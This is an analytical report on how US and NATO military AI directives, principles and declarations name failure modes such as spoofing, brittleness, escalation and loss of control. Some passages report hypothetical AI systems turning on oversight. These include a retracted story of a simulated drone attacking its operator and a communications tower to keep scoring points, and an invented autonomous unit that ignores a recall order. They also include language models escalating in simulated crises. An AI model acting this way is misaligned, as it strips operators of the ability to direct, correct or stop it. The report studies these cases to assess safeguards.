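# Which AI failure modes military AI strategies and declarations name, and which they leave out

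## The six failure modes and how to look for them in official texts

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in imagery, guide drones, sort intelligence and, increasingly, draft plans for commanders. The U.S. Department of Defense made an early attempt to govern such technology with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive to its own staff. Other governments, NATO and a series of international summits have since added strategies, principles and declarations, but there are still few of these documents. Most national AI policies leave out defence or barely mention it, and only a handful give it a section, according to the *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

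Each of these texts rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what can go wrong, who or what causes it, and how. Drafters seldom state these assumptions, so a reader has to infer them from the hazards they mention and the safeguards they order. A list of hazards to check against helps with this. Puscas (2023), in *AI International Security*, notes that AI risks can be classified in many ways. UNIDIR (2023) uses broad groups: cybersecurity, weaknesses intrinsic to the technology, and problems between people and machines. A finer list has six failure modes: automation bias, spoofing, brittleness, escalation, loss of control and goal misspecification. A failure mode is a distinct way in which an AI system, or the people working with it, can produce a harmful result nobody intended, so the list excludes deliberate misuse.

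### Four of the six

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. Their military case is the Patriot, a U.S. Army air-defence system involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In some of them the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a soldier's approval to fire, and the soldier approved firing on a radar track that the computer had misidentified.

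Spoofing means deceiving a system with false signals or inputs. This category also includes other adversarial manipulation, such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the examples from which a system learns. In one inexpensive case of spoofing, Russian forces laid tyres across the wings of parked bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command confirmed the purpose was to confuse missiles that find their target by matching images.

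Brittleness means that a system performs well under familiar conditions but much worse when conditions change. In a test that Military Times dates to 2021, the U.S. Air Force gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*) that accuracy fell to about 25 per cent while the program reported 90 per cent confidence.

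That test showed brittleness rather than spoofing because no enemy had engineered the unfamiliar input. Officials do not always distinguish the two. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the Air Force, once explained "brittle" as easy to trick or manipulate, which describes spoofing.

Unintended escalation is growth in a conflict's intensity or scope that no government chose. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) considers an autonomous weapon that makes an unexpectedly aggressive manoeuvre. Decision-support systems, which advise commanders but do not apply force, could also cause escalation. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns that such software may favour the tactically best move and give too little weight to its political consequences. It cites simulated nuclear crises in which leading language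 models leaned markedly towards escalation under time pressure. Escalation differs from the other five failure modes because it is an effect that any of them could cause. Drafters can therefore mention it without taking a view on what would cause it.

### Three meanings of loss of control

"Loss of control" has the least settled meaning of the six terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues searched the AI literature and several safety-critical industries for an agreed definition and found none (*The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). In American defence documents alone, they found the phrase used for adversaries gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, lost or stolen information, and mishaps in air combat. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date". Three senses of the term matter for military texts.

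An outsider may take over the system. The 2012 U.S. Department of Defense directive refers to this as "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The standard example is a hijacked drone. A spoofed drone is a different case because it remains under its owner's control but acts on false information.

Humans may also be unable to judge or intervene in time, even when nobody has seized the system and every part of it works. In an American planning exercise called DASH-2, human staff produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). An officer who spent one minute reviewing each of those ten plans would need 75 times as long as the software took to write them. This differs from automation bias, in which the operator could have checked the system's output but did not.

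Finally, the system itself may act against its operators' direction. Most writers on AI safety use "loss of control" in this sense, though their definitions differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two prominent ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter and requires systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A drone that ignored one recall order and then ran out of fuel would come close to meeting the European definition but fall well short of the other. Colijn and Podar describe a military scenario in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit as a crisis cools. The unit's objective is to "defend at all costs",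 so it treats the recall as a conflict with that objective and continues. The scenario is invented and illustrates a possibility, not how often it would happen.

These senses call for different remedies. Hijacking calls for encryption, an overwhelmed officer needs slower procedures or fewer recommendations, and a machine that misbehaves calls for better training methods and a reliable off switch. When an official text mentions "loss of control", readers therefore need the surrounding words to tell which sense the drafters meant.

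### Meeting the specification and still doing harm

Goal misspecification occurs when the objective given to a system differs from what its designers want, so the system can do harm while working as specified. The best-known military illustration is a story that Colonel Hamilton told a London conference in May 2023 and later withdrew. In the story, a drone was trained in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites and earned points for each one, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused. The drone attacked the operator, and when its trainers deducted points for that, it attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton later called this a thought experiment from outside the military and said the Air Force had never run such a simulation, so the story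 illustrates how the failure could happen but isn't evidence of how often it does.

Let $\pi$ be a way of behaving, $G_S(\pi)$ its expected score under the specified criterion, and $G_H(\pi)$ its expected score by the human objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) uses these symbols to point out that $G_S \neq G_H$ does not by itself establish a defect that matters. If one score were always double the other, for instance, both would rank every behaviour in the same order and the difference would be harmless. The difference matters when some behaviour open to the system has a high $G_S$ and a very low $G_H$, as killing the operator does in Hamilton's story.

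More reliable engineering therefore does not solve the problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) traces it to the way people specify the task, not to the learning algorithm, and a system that pursues a bad objective more competently will do more damage. To tell the failures apart, an investigator can ask whether the system did what its specification required. If it failed to do so under the conditions it was built for, it malfunctioned. If it failed because conditions had changed, it was brittle. If it did what was required, and meeting the specification caused the harm, the specification was at fault. Goal misgeneralisation, where the designers specify the right goal but the system carries it over badly to new situations, is a borderline case closer to brittleness. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of software rewarded for advice that fits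 existing doctrine, which then copes poorly with an enemy who uses irregular tactics.

Real accidents rarely keep to one category. On the night of 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The inquiry's findings, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), separate several of the strands:

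- The Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight profile. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought that they should have been much tighter and fitted to the known Iraqi threat. This is misspecification.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the Patriot's electronic challenge, had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure. This is plain malfunction.
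- The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which is a recipe for automation bias.
- The crew had about one minute to decide. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This comes close to loss of control in the sense of too little time to judge.

The Patriot crew had also complied with their rules of engagement. An account of the accident that stopped at "human error" or "technical fault" would miss the over-broad criteria, which worked as written. Field evidence of such failures is scarce. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that most clear examples of AI systems exploiting a faulty objective came from toy environments, and that none had been catastrophic. The Tornado case was deadly but simpler, because people wrote a bad rule and no learning system exploited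 a loophole in it.

### Four kinds of document

The weight an omission deserves depends on who wrote the text and for whom. A strategy sets a ministry's direction and ambitions, and also serves as an advertisement to industry, allies and voters. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its AI strategy, tells its business units to pursue the forms of AI most relevant to them, guided by the strategy and by head office. This guides the organisation but imposes few duties that anyone could fail to meet.

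A binding internal directive is closer to an order. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, binds every organisation within the department but nobody outside it. It requires approval from three senior officials for certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need. Its readers are engineers, testers and commanders, who need specific hazards to design against.

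Principles are short statements of values. The American set has five: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Principles have little force on their own, but other documents can give them force. The U.S. defence secretary adopted the five by memorandum in 2020, and the 2023 directive then required weapon developers to comply with them.

A political declaration is a public promise among governments that has no legal force. Examples include the U.S.-led Political Declaration on military AI and the documents produced by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, 2024 and 2026. UNIDIR credits both processes with raising awareness and serving as incubators for policy. Drafters of declarations have to find wording that many governments can accept. The main verbs in the 2023 REAIM Call to Action are "recognise", "invite" and "encourage",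 and it invites companies and universities as well as states. Testers may have no duty to look for a hazard that is missing from a directive, but a hazard may be missing from a declaration only because one delegation disliked the phrase.

### Four grades, and one paragraph graded

Official wording can acknowledge a failure mode more or less openly, and four grades capture the difference. Spoofing can illustrate all of them.

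| Grade | What appears in the text | Illustration for spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The term itself | The 2023 U.S. directive requires AI resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" |
| Described | The mechanism, without the term | A warning that an enemy may plant false sensor readings |
| Implied | Only a matching safeguard | An order to test against enemy countermeasures, with no word on what they are |
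| Absent | Nothing | The 2023 Call to Action, which contains nothing on deception by an enemy |

Official texts often use the phrase "unintended behaviour", which covers anything a system does that its operators did not want, whether because of a malfunction, brittleness, a bad objective or a machine acting against direction. The American principle "governable", for example, calls for the ability to switch off systems that show such behaviour. Because the phrase doesn't specify a mechanism, it alone counts as at most "implied" for any of these failure modes.

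Paragraph 13 of the REAIM Call to Action shows how the grading works for automation bias. In it, the supporters recognise that military personnel should understand the AI they use and its limitations, and call for training on "the manner of user interaction and reliance on the AI systems", in order "to avoid an undesirable effect". The term "automation bias" appears nowhere in the document, which rules out the grade "named". The same paragraph mentions "potential biases in data", but that is a flaw in what the machine learned, not a habit of the people using it. The grade is "described" because the paragraph does include the mechanism, in which the way people rely on a system can lead to harm.

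"Described" is the better grade for this paragraph, but only just, because the drafters went further than a general call for training and singled out reliance as a source of harm. A stricter reader could grade it "implied", since the only safeguard it offers is training and it never mentions *too much* reliance. Too little reliance can also kill. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after their AEGIS combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, a case that Kahn and colleagues discuss. Two careful readers may well differ by one step on wording this vague.

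Even an undisputed grade measures wording, which is a poor gauge of concern. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control" many times. The 2023 version drops the phrase but keeps the concern about outsiders, now described as "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". A simple count of the phrase would wrongly suggest that the Pentagon had stopped worrying. Wording can also overstate concern, since officials can copy a fashionable term from an ally's text without having thought much about it.

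Governments have good reason to keep the weaknesses of their own weapons in classified annexes and test reports, so a failure mode absent from the public text may be discussed at length in those documents. Public texts also depend on one another. The 2023 directive leaves the definition of "robust AI" to a separate departmental strategy, so a reader who grades the directive alone will miss whatever that definition covers.

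English translators may write "control" for two different Russian words: *kontrol'*, which usually means checking or supervision, and *upravlenie*, which is closer to steering. Russian officials who call for *kontrol'* over a weapon may therefore be asking for less than the English version suggests.

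## The US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed official list of the ways an autonomous weapon can fail. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version on 21 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, no other country had published so detailed a policy at the time. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the reissue of 25 January 2023. Both versions define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. The directive allows both kinds and aims to make failures "that could lead to unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. Much of its threat model is therefore in the glossary definitions of "failure" and "unintended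 engagement".

### Twelve causes of failure

The U.S. Department of Defense defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". It then gives a non-exhaustive list of twelve possible causes, which has barely changed since 2012.

| Cause in the glossary | Illustration | Closest failure mode |
|---|---|---|
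| Human error | An operator enters the wrong coordinates | None in particular |
| Faulty human-machine interaction | An operator misreads what the weapon is about to do | Automation bias, among other things |
| Malfunctions | A power supply breaks | None |
| Communications degradation | The link to the supervising operator drops | Loss of control (no time or means to intervene) |
| Software coding errors | A programmer's slip makes the software depart from its specification | None |
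| Enemy cyber-attacks | An intruder takes over the guidance system | Loss of control (hijacking) |
| Infiltration into the supply chain | A supplier delivers a doctored chip or corrupted training data | Loss of control (hijacking); spoofing |
| Jamming | Noise drowns out the radio link | Loss of control (no time or means to intervene) |
| Spoofing | False navigation signals lead a drone off course | Spoofing |
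| Decoys | An inflatable tank draws a missile | Spoofing |
| Other enemy countermeasures | Smoke hides a vehicle's outline | Spoofing or brittleness |
| Unanticipated situations on the battlefield | The weapon meets terrain that its testers never tried | Brittleness |

Half of these causes are enemy actions, and spoofing is the only one of the six failure modes that the glossary names. Brittleness counts as "described". The word does not appear, but "unanticipated situations" covers failures caused by changed conditions, and the 2023 revision added a requirement to monitor fielded weapons for changes in their surroundings, data and use. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023), a line-by-line commentary by the former official who led the 2012 drafting group, links the new monitoring requirement to the brittleness of AI systems.

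Neither version of the directive uses the term "automation bias". The phrase "faulty human-machine interaction" doesn't specify what goes wrong, and could cover a confusing display as well as an operator who trusts the machine too much. The safeguards are relevant because they require screens to make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the machine, and require the services to teach operators the limits of the weapon's autonomy. But unlike the REAIM Call to Action, the directive never singles out reliance on the machine as a source of harm, so the grade is "implied".

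Goal misspecification is the hardest of the six to grade. The listed coding errors are a different fault, but the definition of failure could cover misspecification because it says "intended *or* designed". The Patriot that destroyed the British Tornado performed as designed but not as anyone intended, so it would count as a failure, though of the twelve causes only the catch-all "human error" fits it. The 2023 review guidelines are a better match. Before development begins, reviewers must verify that a weapon's design and planned use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets. A reviewer who took this seriously would have asked whether the Patriot's criteria were too broad. The directive therefore contains a matching safeguard but does not state the hazard, so the grade is again "implied".

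### Control, and why the word went

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive uses "loss of control" eleven times. Three of these uses add "to unauthorized parties", which means hijacking. The other eight have only "loss of control of the system". These are probably shorthand for the longer phrase, since one refers back to a passage that contains it, but an engineer could have read them as including a weapon that had not been hijacked but that nobody could stop.

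When the 2023 drafters removed the phrase, Human Rights Watch objected that "control" usefully covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An unnamed Pentagon official said at a briefing for civil society that the department had cut the word "for technical accuracy" and because people kept asking how control differed from judgement. The group also notes that American diplomats had repeatedly opposed the word "control" in multilateral talks on autonomous weapons. The deletion may therefore reflect the US negotiating position as much as any change in engineers' concerns.

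Hijacking therefore counts as "named" in the 2012 directive and "described" in the 2023 version, which keeps the concern about outside interference. The other two senses of loss of control count as "implied". For example, an operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies that the operator may not have time to do so.

The drafters also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if the link failed. The rule may survive in substance, because a weapon able to do so would now count as autonomous and normally need senior approval. But it was the only passage that specified what a weapon must not do when its link fails. Jamming, a listed cause of failure, has also been used as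 a reason to give weapons more autonomy. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, argued in War on the Rocks in 2025 that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

### Unintended engagements and the absence of escalation

The 2023 glossary defines an unintended engagement as "the use of force against persons or objects" that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition referred to force "resulting in damage to" such persons or objects. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording excludes indirect harm, such as when a strike wrecks civilian infrastructure that people depend on. The Pentagon official replied that the drafters meant to broaden the term.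 The group's reading seems too pessimistic, since both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, but the new wording is unclear because an official had to explain that it was meant to be broader.

Either way, the definition covers only what the weapon hits. If an autonomous interceptor shot down a foreign reconnaissance drone, as its commander intended, and the other government answered with a missile strike, the definition would not cover the case, because the target was intended and there was no collateral damage. Neither version contains the word "escalation" in its policy statement, review guidelines or glossary. Some safeguards would still help contain a crisis. Since 2023 a weapon must complete its engagements within a set time and area, or else stop or consult its operator, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field weapons unbounded in time or area. But these limits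 are meant to keep force within a commander's intentions, and no passage instructs reviewers to consider how an adversary might respond, so the grade for escalation is "absent".

The 2023 directive includes a new sentence on how much failure the department will tolerate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch considers never engaging to be the right choice in some cases, notably when a weapon targets people.

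### Testing against an adversary who adapts

Weapons must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and the 2023 version added that these adversaries will be taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The addition requires testers to simulate an enemy that uses countermeasures, but not to plan for every conceivable one.

Engineers verify that the hardware and software match the specification and validate that the result serves its users' needs, which should reveal a bad objective. They repeat cyber tests as the design develops and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers also confirm that the weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

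The directive calls for more testing after changes to a weapon. It treats a weapon as having operating states, such as searching or tracking, and a "state transition matrix" that characterises its ability to move from one to another. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require testing the whole system again, because adding one state can add many transitions. A system with five states has up to 20 possible transitions, and one with six has up to 30. These requirements are in tension with rapid reprogramming, since every hurried fix also needs new tests.

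The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", a phrase Human Rights Watch counts six times in the new text. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. The change is defensible because no finite series of tests can ensure that a weapon will always work as anticipated. The weakness is that the public text gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

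### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check the targeting logic, the scope for human judgement, protection against tampering, test evidence and the weapon's legality. An approved weapon must return for review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, a rule that Scharre considers particularly important.

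The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some electronic attacks do.

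A Patriot battery guarding an air base seems to fall into the second group. The rules on design and testing still apply to it, but the senior review focuses on new uses of autonomy and leaves out the kind of system with the best-documented record of killing the wrong people. The 2023 version also extended this exemption to networked defence, where the weapon and its supervisors are in different places. Scharre notes that people beside a malfunctioning weapon can shut it down by hand. Remote supervisors depend on a link, and a degraded link is one of the twelve causes of failure.

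The 2023 version of the directive made the waiver for urgent military need easier to request. Any one of the three reviewing officials may now ask the deputy secretary for it, whereas the 2012 version required all three to ask together. The 2012 version also barred the waiver from covering the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the military departments to carry out a legal review.

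The review's practical effect is unclear. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. After the directive was reissued, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of questions to the department about how it was carrying out the new process.

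### What falls outside

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines or unexploded ordnance. The 2023 revision added an exclusion for systems "that are not weapon systems", so the directive does not cover most decision-support software. A program that ranks possible targets for a headquarters does not need senior review under 3000.09, even if an officer approves everything it recommends.

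The boundary is somewhat unclear because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators". The same software could therefore be covered by the rules as part of a missile battery but not on an analyst's desk. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes closing this gap by treating an AI-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. The gap matters most for automation bias, because advisory software has an effect only through the people who accept its advice.

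### "Governable" and the other principles

The 2023 text also sets out the five AI Ethical Principles of 2020. "Responsible" calls on personnel to use appropriate judgement and care. "Equitable" commits the department to minimise "unintended bias in AI capabilities", which refers to bias in the machine, not in its users. "Traceable" requires staff to understand the technology and how the department developed it. "Reliable" calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them, which indirectly guards against brittleness.

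The "governable" principle comes closest to the third sense of loss of control, a system acting against direction. Under it, AI should fulfil its intended functions, and it should be possible to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and, if prevention fails, to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The wording does not specify whether the AI or the department must do the detecting. This matters because a system pursuing a badly chosen objective will not detect a problem, and a distant operator may notice it too late. The breadth of "unintended behavior" makes the principle easy to accept. The US-led Political Declaration later reused much of the wording.

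### Origins of the list and readings of the 2023 changes

Neither version of the directive cites an accident, and Scharre's commentary doesn't link any to the directive's list of causes. Some of the listed causes resemble those of the Patriot losses of 2003. If the drafters had those losses in mind, they left out the overly broad targeting criteria, which the British inquiry had identified by 2004. The list also includes jamming, spoofing and decoys, which are older concerns of electronic warfare.

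The list's date may also help explain why it omits corrupted training data and badly chosen objectives. The department issued it in 2012, the year in which Scharre places the start of the deep learning revolution, the rise of systems that learn from large amounts of data. The 2023 drafters added requirements for AI to the sections on design and testing but left the twelve causes unchanged.

Defenders of the reissue present this continuity as deliberate. Horowitz said in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, as Breaking Defense reported, and in January 2023 he described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", prompted by a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years. Lawfare also emphasised clarity, and noted that some leaders inside the department had treated the old review as a barrier to autonomous systems. Human Rights Watch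 agreed that little had changed. It acknowledged improvements, including the geographical limits, but thought the department had missed a chance to prohibit anything.

### The order to rewrite it in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim is that autonomous weapons should "respect the chain of command". This could mean that a weapon must not ignore a recall, or that a unit must not use one without authority.

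A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of compressed testing, including friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that a foreign adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident and so make a host country withdraw its permission for American bases or flights. This is spoofing for a political purpose, and the definition of an unintended engagement does not cover the loss of a base.

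The order also reopened an argument about definitions. The 2023 drafters had tried to settle where semi-autonomy ends by defining a "specific target group", which could be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile sent against that formation is semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous. Scharre regarded this as the most significant clarification in the reissue, but the disagreement continued. In July 2026, Tan observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favoured an update over a wholesale revision. The CSIS proposal goes further and would cover targeting software that the present scope clause leaves out.

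A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would put design and safety requirements for these weapons into law, so the Pentagon could not rewrite them by itself. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own provisions, which stress human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

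The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Yet Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was by then setting deadlines for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. No waiver has become public, but that is weak evidence that the deputy secretary has granted none. Even a legislative provision on waivers collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls only for notice to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, not for publication.

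## NATO's two AI strategies

NATO cannot command its members' armed forces as the Pentagon directs its own staff, so its AI texts contain only what every member government will accept. Defence ministers endorsed the first AI strategy in October 2021, and allied leaders endorsed a revision at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), an official overview updated on 30 November 2026, still lists these two as the alliance's AI strategies. NATO published a 20-paragraph summary of the revision at its launch but not the full document. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) calls the public 2021 text a summary too.

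### What each Principle guards against

NATO's 2021 strategy centres on six Principles of Responsible Use, a baseline for AI in defence. None of them names a failure mode, so readers have to infer the hazards from the safeguards.

The reliability principle addresses brittleness by requiring AI applications to have "explicit, well-defined use cases". The allies commit to testing each system's safety, security and robustness within those use cases throughout its life. A program certified to find vehicles in desert imagery would therefore need new evidence before being used over forest. But brittle systems fail just outside their use cases, and tests within a use case reveal little about what happens there.

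Governability covers more failure modes. Its wording comes largely from the American principle "governable". Like that principle, it includes an off switch for systems that show "unintended behaviour", which guards against a machine acting against instructions. The Principles come closest to naming goal misspecification where they require AI to keep to its "intended functions" and avoid "unintended consequences". NATO added a requirement for "appropriate human-machine interaction", the phrase most likely to cover automation bias.

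The principle of explainability and traceability also helps here, since operators can check a recommendation only if they can understand its basis. The principle of responsibility and accountability requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and makes humans answer for the result. An officer who has to answer for a strike has a reason to check the machine's advice, but the principle does not provide more time to do so. Lawfulness does not correspond to any one failure mode, because a system used legally could still fail in all six ways.

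The sixth principle, bias mitigation, concerns "unintended bias" in data and in the development and use of AI, not automation bias. The strategy narrows this to "biases against individual traits, such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes". That description fits recruitment software or face recognition better than target recognition. A program trained on too few pictures of civilian lorries could mistake them for military ones, and that error would involve no personal trait.

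### From attacks on allied AI to disinformation

The 2021 strategy is most explicit about attacks by adversaries. Under the heading "Minimising Interference in Allied AI", NATO predicts that some states and other actors will try "to exploit defects or limitations within our AI technologies". The strategy commits the allies to protect AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". It describes the mechanism of spoofing and data poisoning, in which an attacker exploits a weakness in the AI, but does not use either term. To counter such attacks, it proposes threat analysis frameworks, security audits that "stress-test" the systems, and AI-enabled cyber defence.

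NATO thus acknowledges defects in its AI only as weaknesses an enemy could exploit, although the U.S. Air Force's experimental targeting program failed with no enemy involved. The Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022 also focuses on adversaries. In it, NATO writes that "There are also risks", then describes competitors' heavy investment in the technology. A later paragraph calls for protection against "interference and deception in our systems". The word "deception" is about as close as NATO's public policy comes to naming spoofing.

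NATO wrote the 2024 revision with generative AI in mind and called it vital to use such systems "as soon as possible". The summary lists several new concerns: good public data for training AI may become scarce, large models need a great deal of computing power and energy, accountability may become unclear when people and machines work as a team, and civilian products may cause technical and governance problems in military settings. The last concern comes close to describing brittleness.

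The 2024 revision keeps the heading about minimising "adversarial interference", but none of the three paragraphs under it mentions an attack on allied AI. The longest covers disinformation, "the weaponization of gendered narratives", gender-based violence facilitated by technology, and AI-enabled information operations. These could affect elections, demoralise armed forces and reduce trust in institutions. They are all deliberate uses of AI by others, so they fall outside the six failure modes. Adversaries are as prominent as in the 2021 strategy, but the emphasis has moved from attacks on NATO's AI to adversaries' use of their own.

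The same part of the summary contains its broadest warning: "Safety concerns arising from emerging AI technologies are significant, particularly for military use." NATO doesn't specify the concerns, and the next sentence moves on to influencing international norms and standards. Because the warning appears under a heading about adversaries, it is unclear whether the danger comes from the technology or from an enemy. The sentence therefore receives no grade for any failure mode, although it is the clearest admission in either text that AI safety is a military problem.

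### Grading the two texts

The 2024 summary lists the six Principles by name without repeating their wording. The grades below give it credit for them anyway.

| Failure mode | 2021 strategy | 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied: "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Implied, through the Principles |
| Spoofing and other manipulation | Described: enemies exploit "defects or limitations" | Implied: a heading on "adversarial interference" |
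| Brittleness | Implied: robustness tests within each use case | Implied: tests under varied conditions |
| Escalation | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control: hijacking | Described: "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" | Implied: the same heading |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | Implied: human judgement and interaction | Implied, through the Principles |
| Loss of control: system acts against direction | Implied: deactivation of misbehaving systems | Implied, through the Principles |
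| Goal misspecification | Implied: "intended functions", validation | Implied, through the Principles |

The "implied" grades make the 2021 strategy look more thorough than it is, because four of them rest on a single sentence, the one about governability. A stricter reader who thought "appropriate human-machine interaction" too vague to match any hazard would mark automation bias as absent.

Neither strategy mentions the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The verb "escalate" occurs once, in the opening paragraph of the 2021 strategy, but the statement that AI will "escalate the speed of the threats we face" refers to faster threats from others. The omission is odd for an alliance that counts crisis management among its three core tasks. Outside analysts have been more direct. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military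 AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves "more room for human error and miscalculation".

*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that an alliance can also escalate in a way that a single state cannot. Suppose several allies link their sensors and weapons in one network. One requires a human to authorise each engagement, while another lets the machine engage by itself inside an approved area. If the network acts on the looser rule, the cautious ally learns afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbid, and the whole coalition faces the consequences. The Principles require each ally's systems to be accountable and governable, but they don't settle whose rule applies.

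Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form and that shared systems default to the strictest one. This would close the gap, but one cautious government could slow the defence of everyone else on the network. Oktenli accepts that the danger is "not yet a live crisis", and NATO's joint targeting doctrine still describes a phased process built around commanders' decisions.

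### The tools behind the summaries

In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to produce testing, certification and assessment tools. NATO could fairly say that a list of technical faults belongs in these tools rather than in a strategy. The board's public founding text names none of the six failure modes. NATO describes the planned certificate as a "process standard", which means it would cover how a team builds and manages a system more than how the system performs. Project leaders assess their own adherence to the Principles, and member states can choose whether to use the tools. The board must also avoid putting "unnecessary barriers" in the way of adoption.

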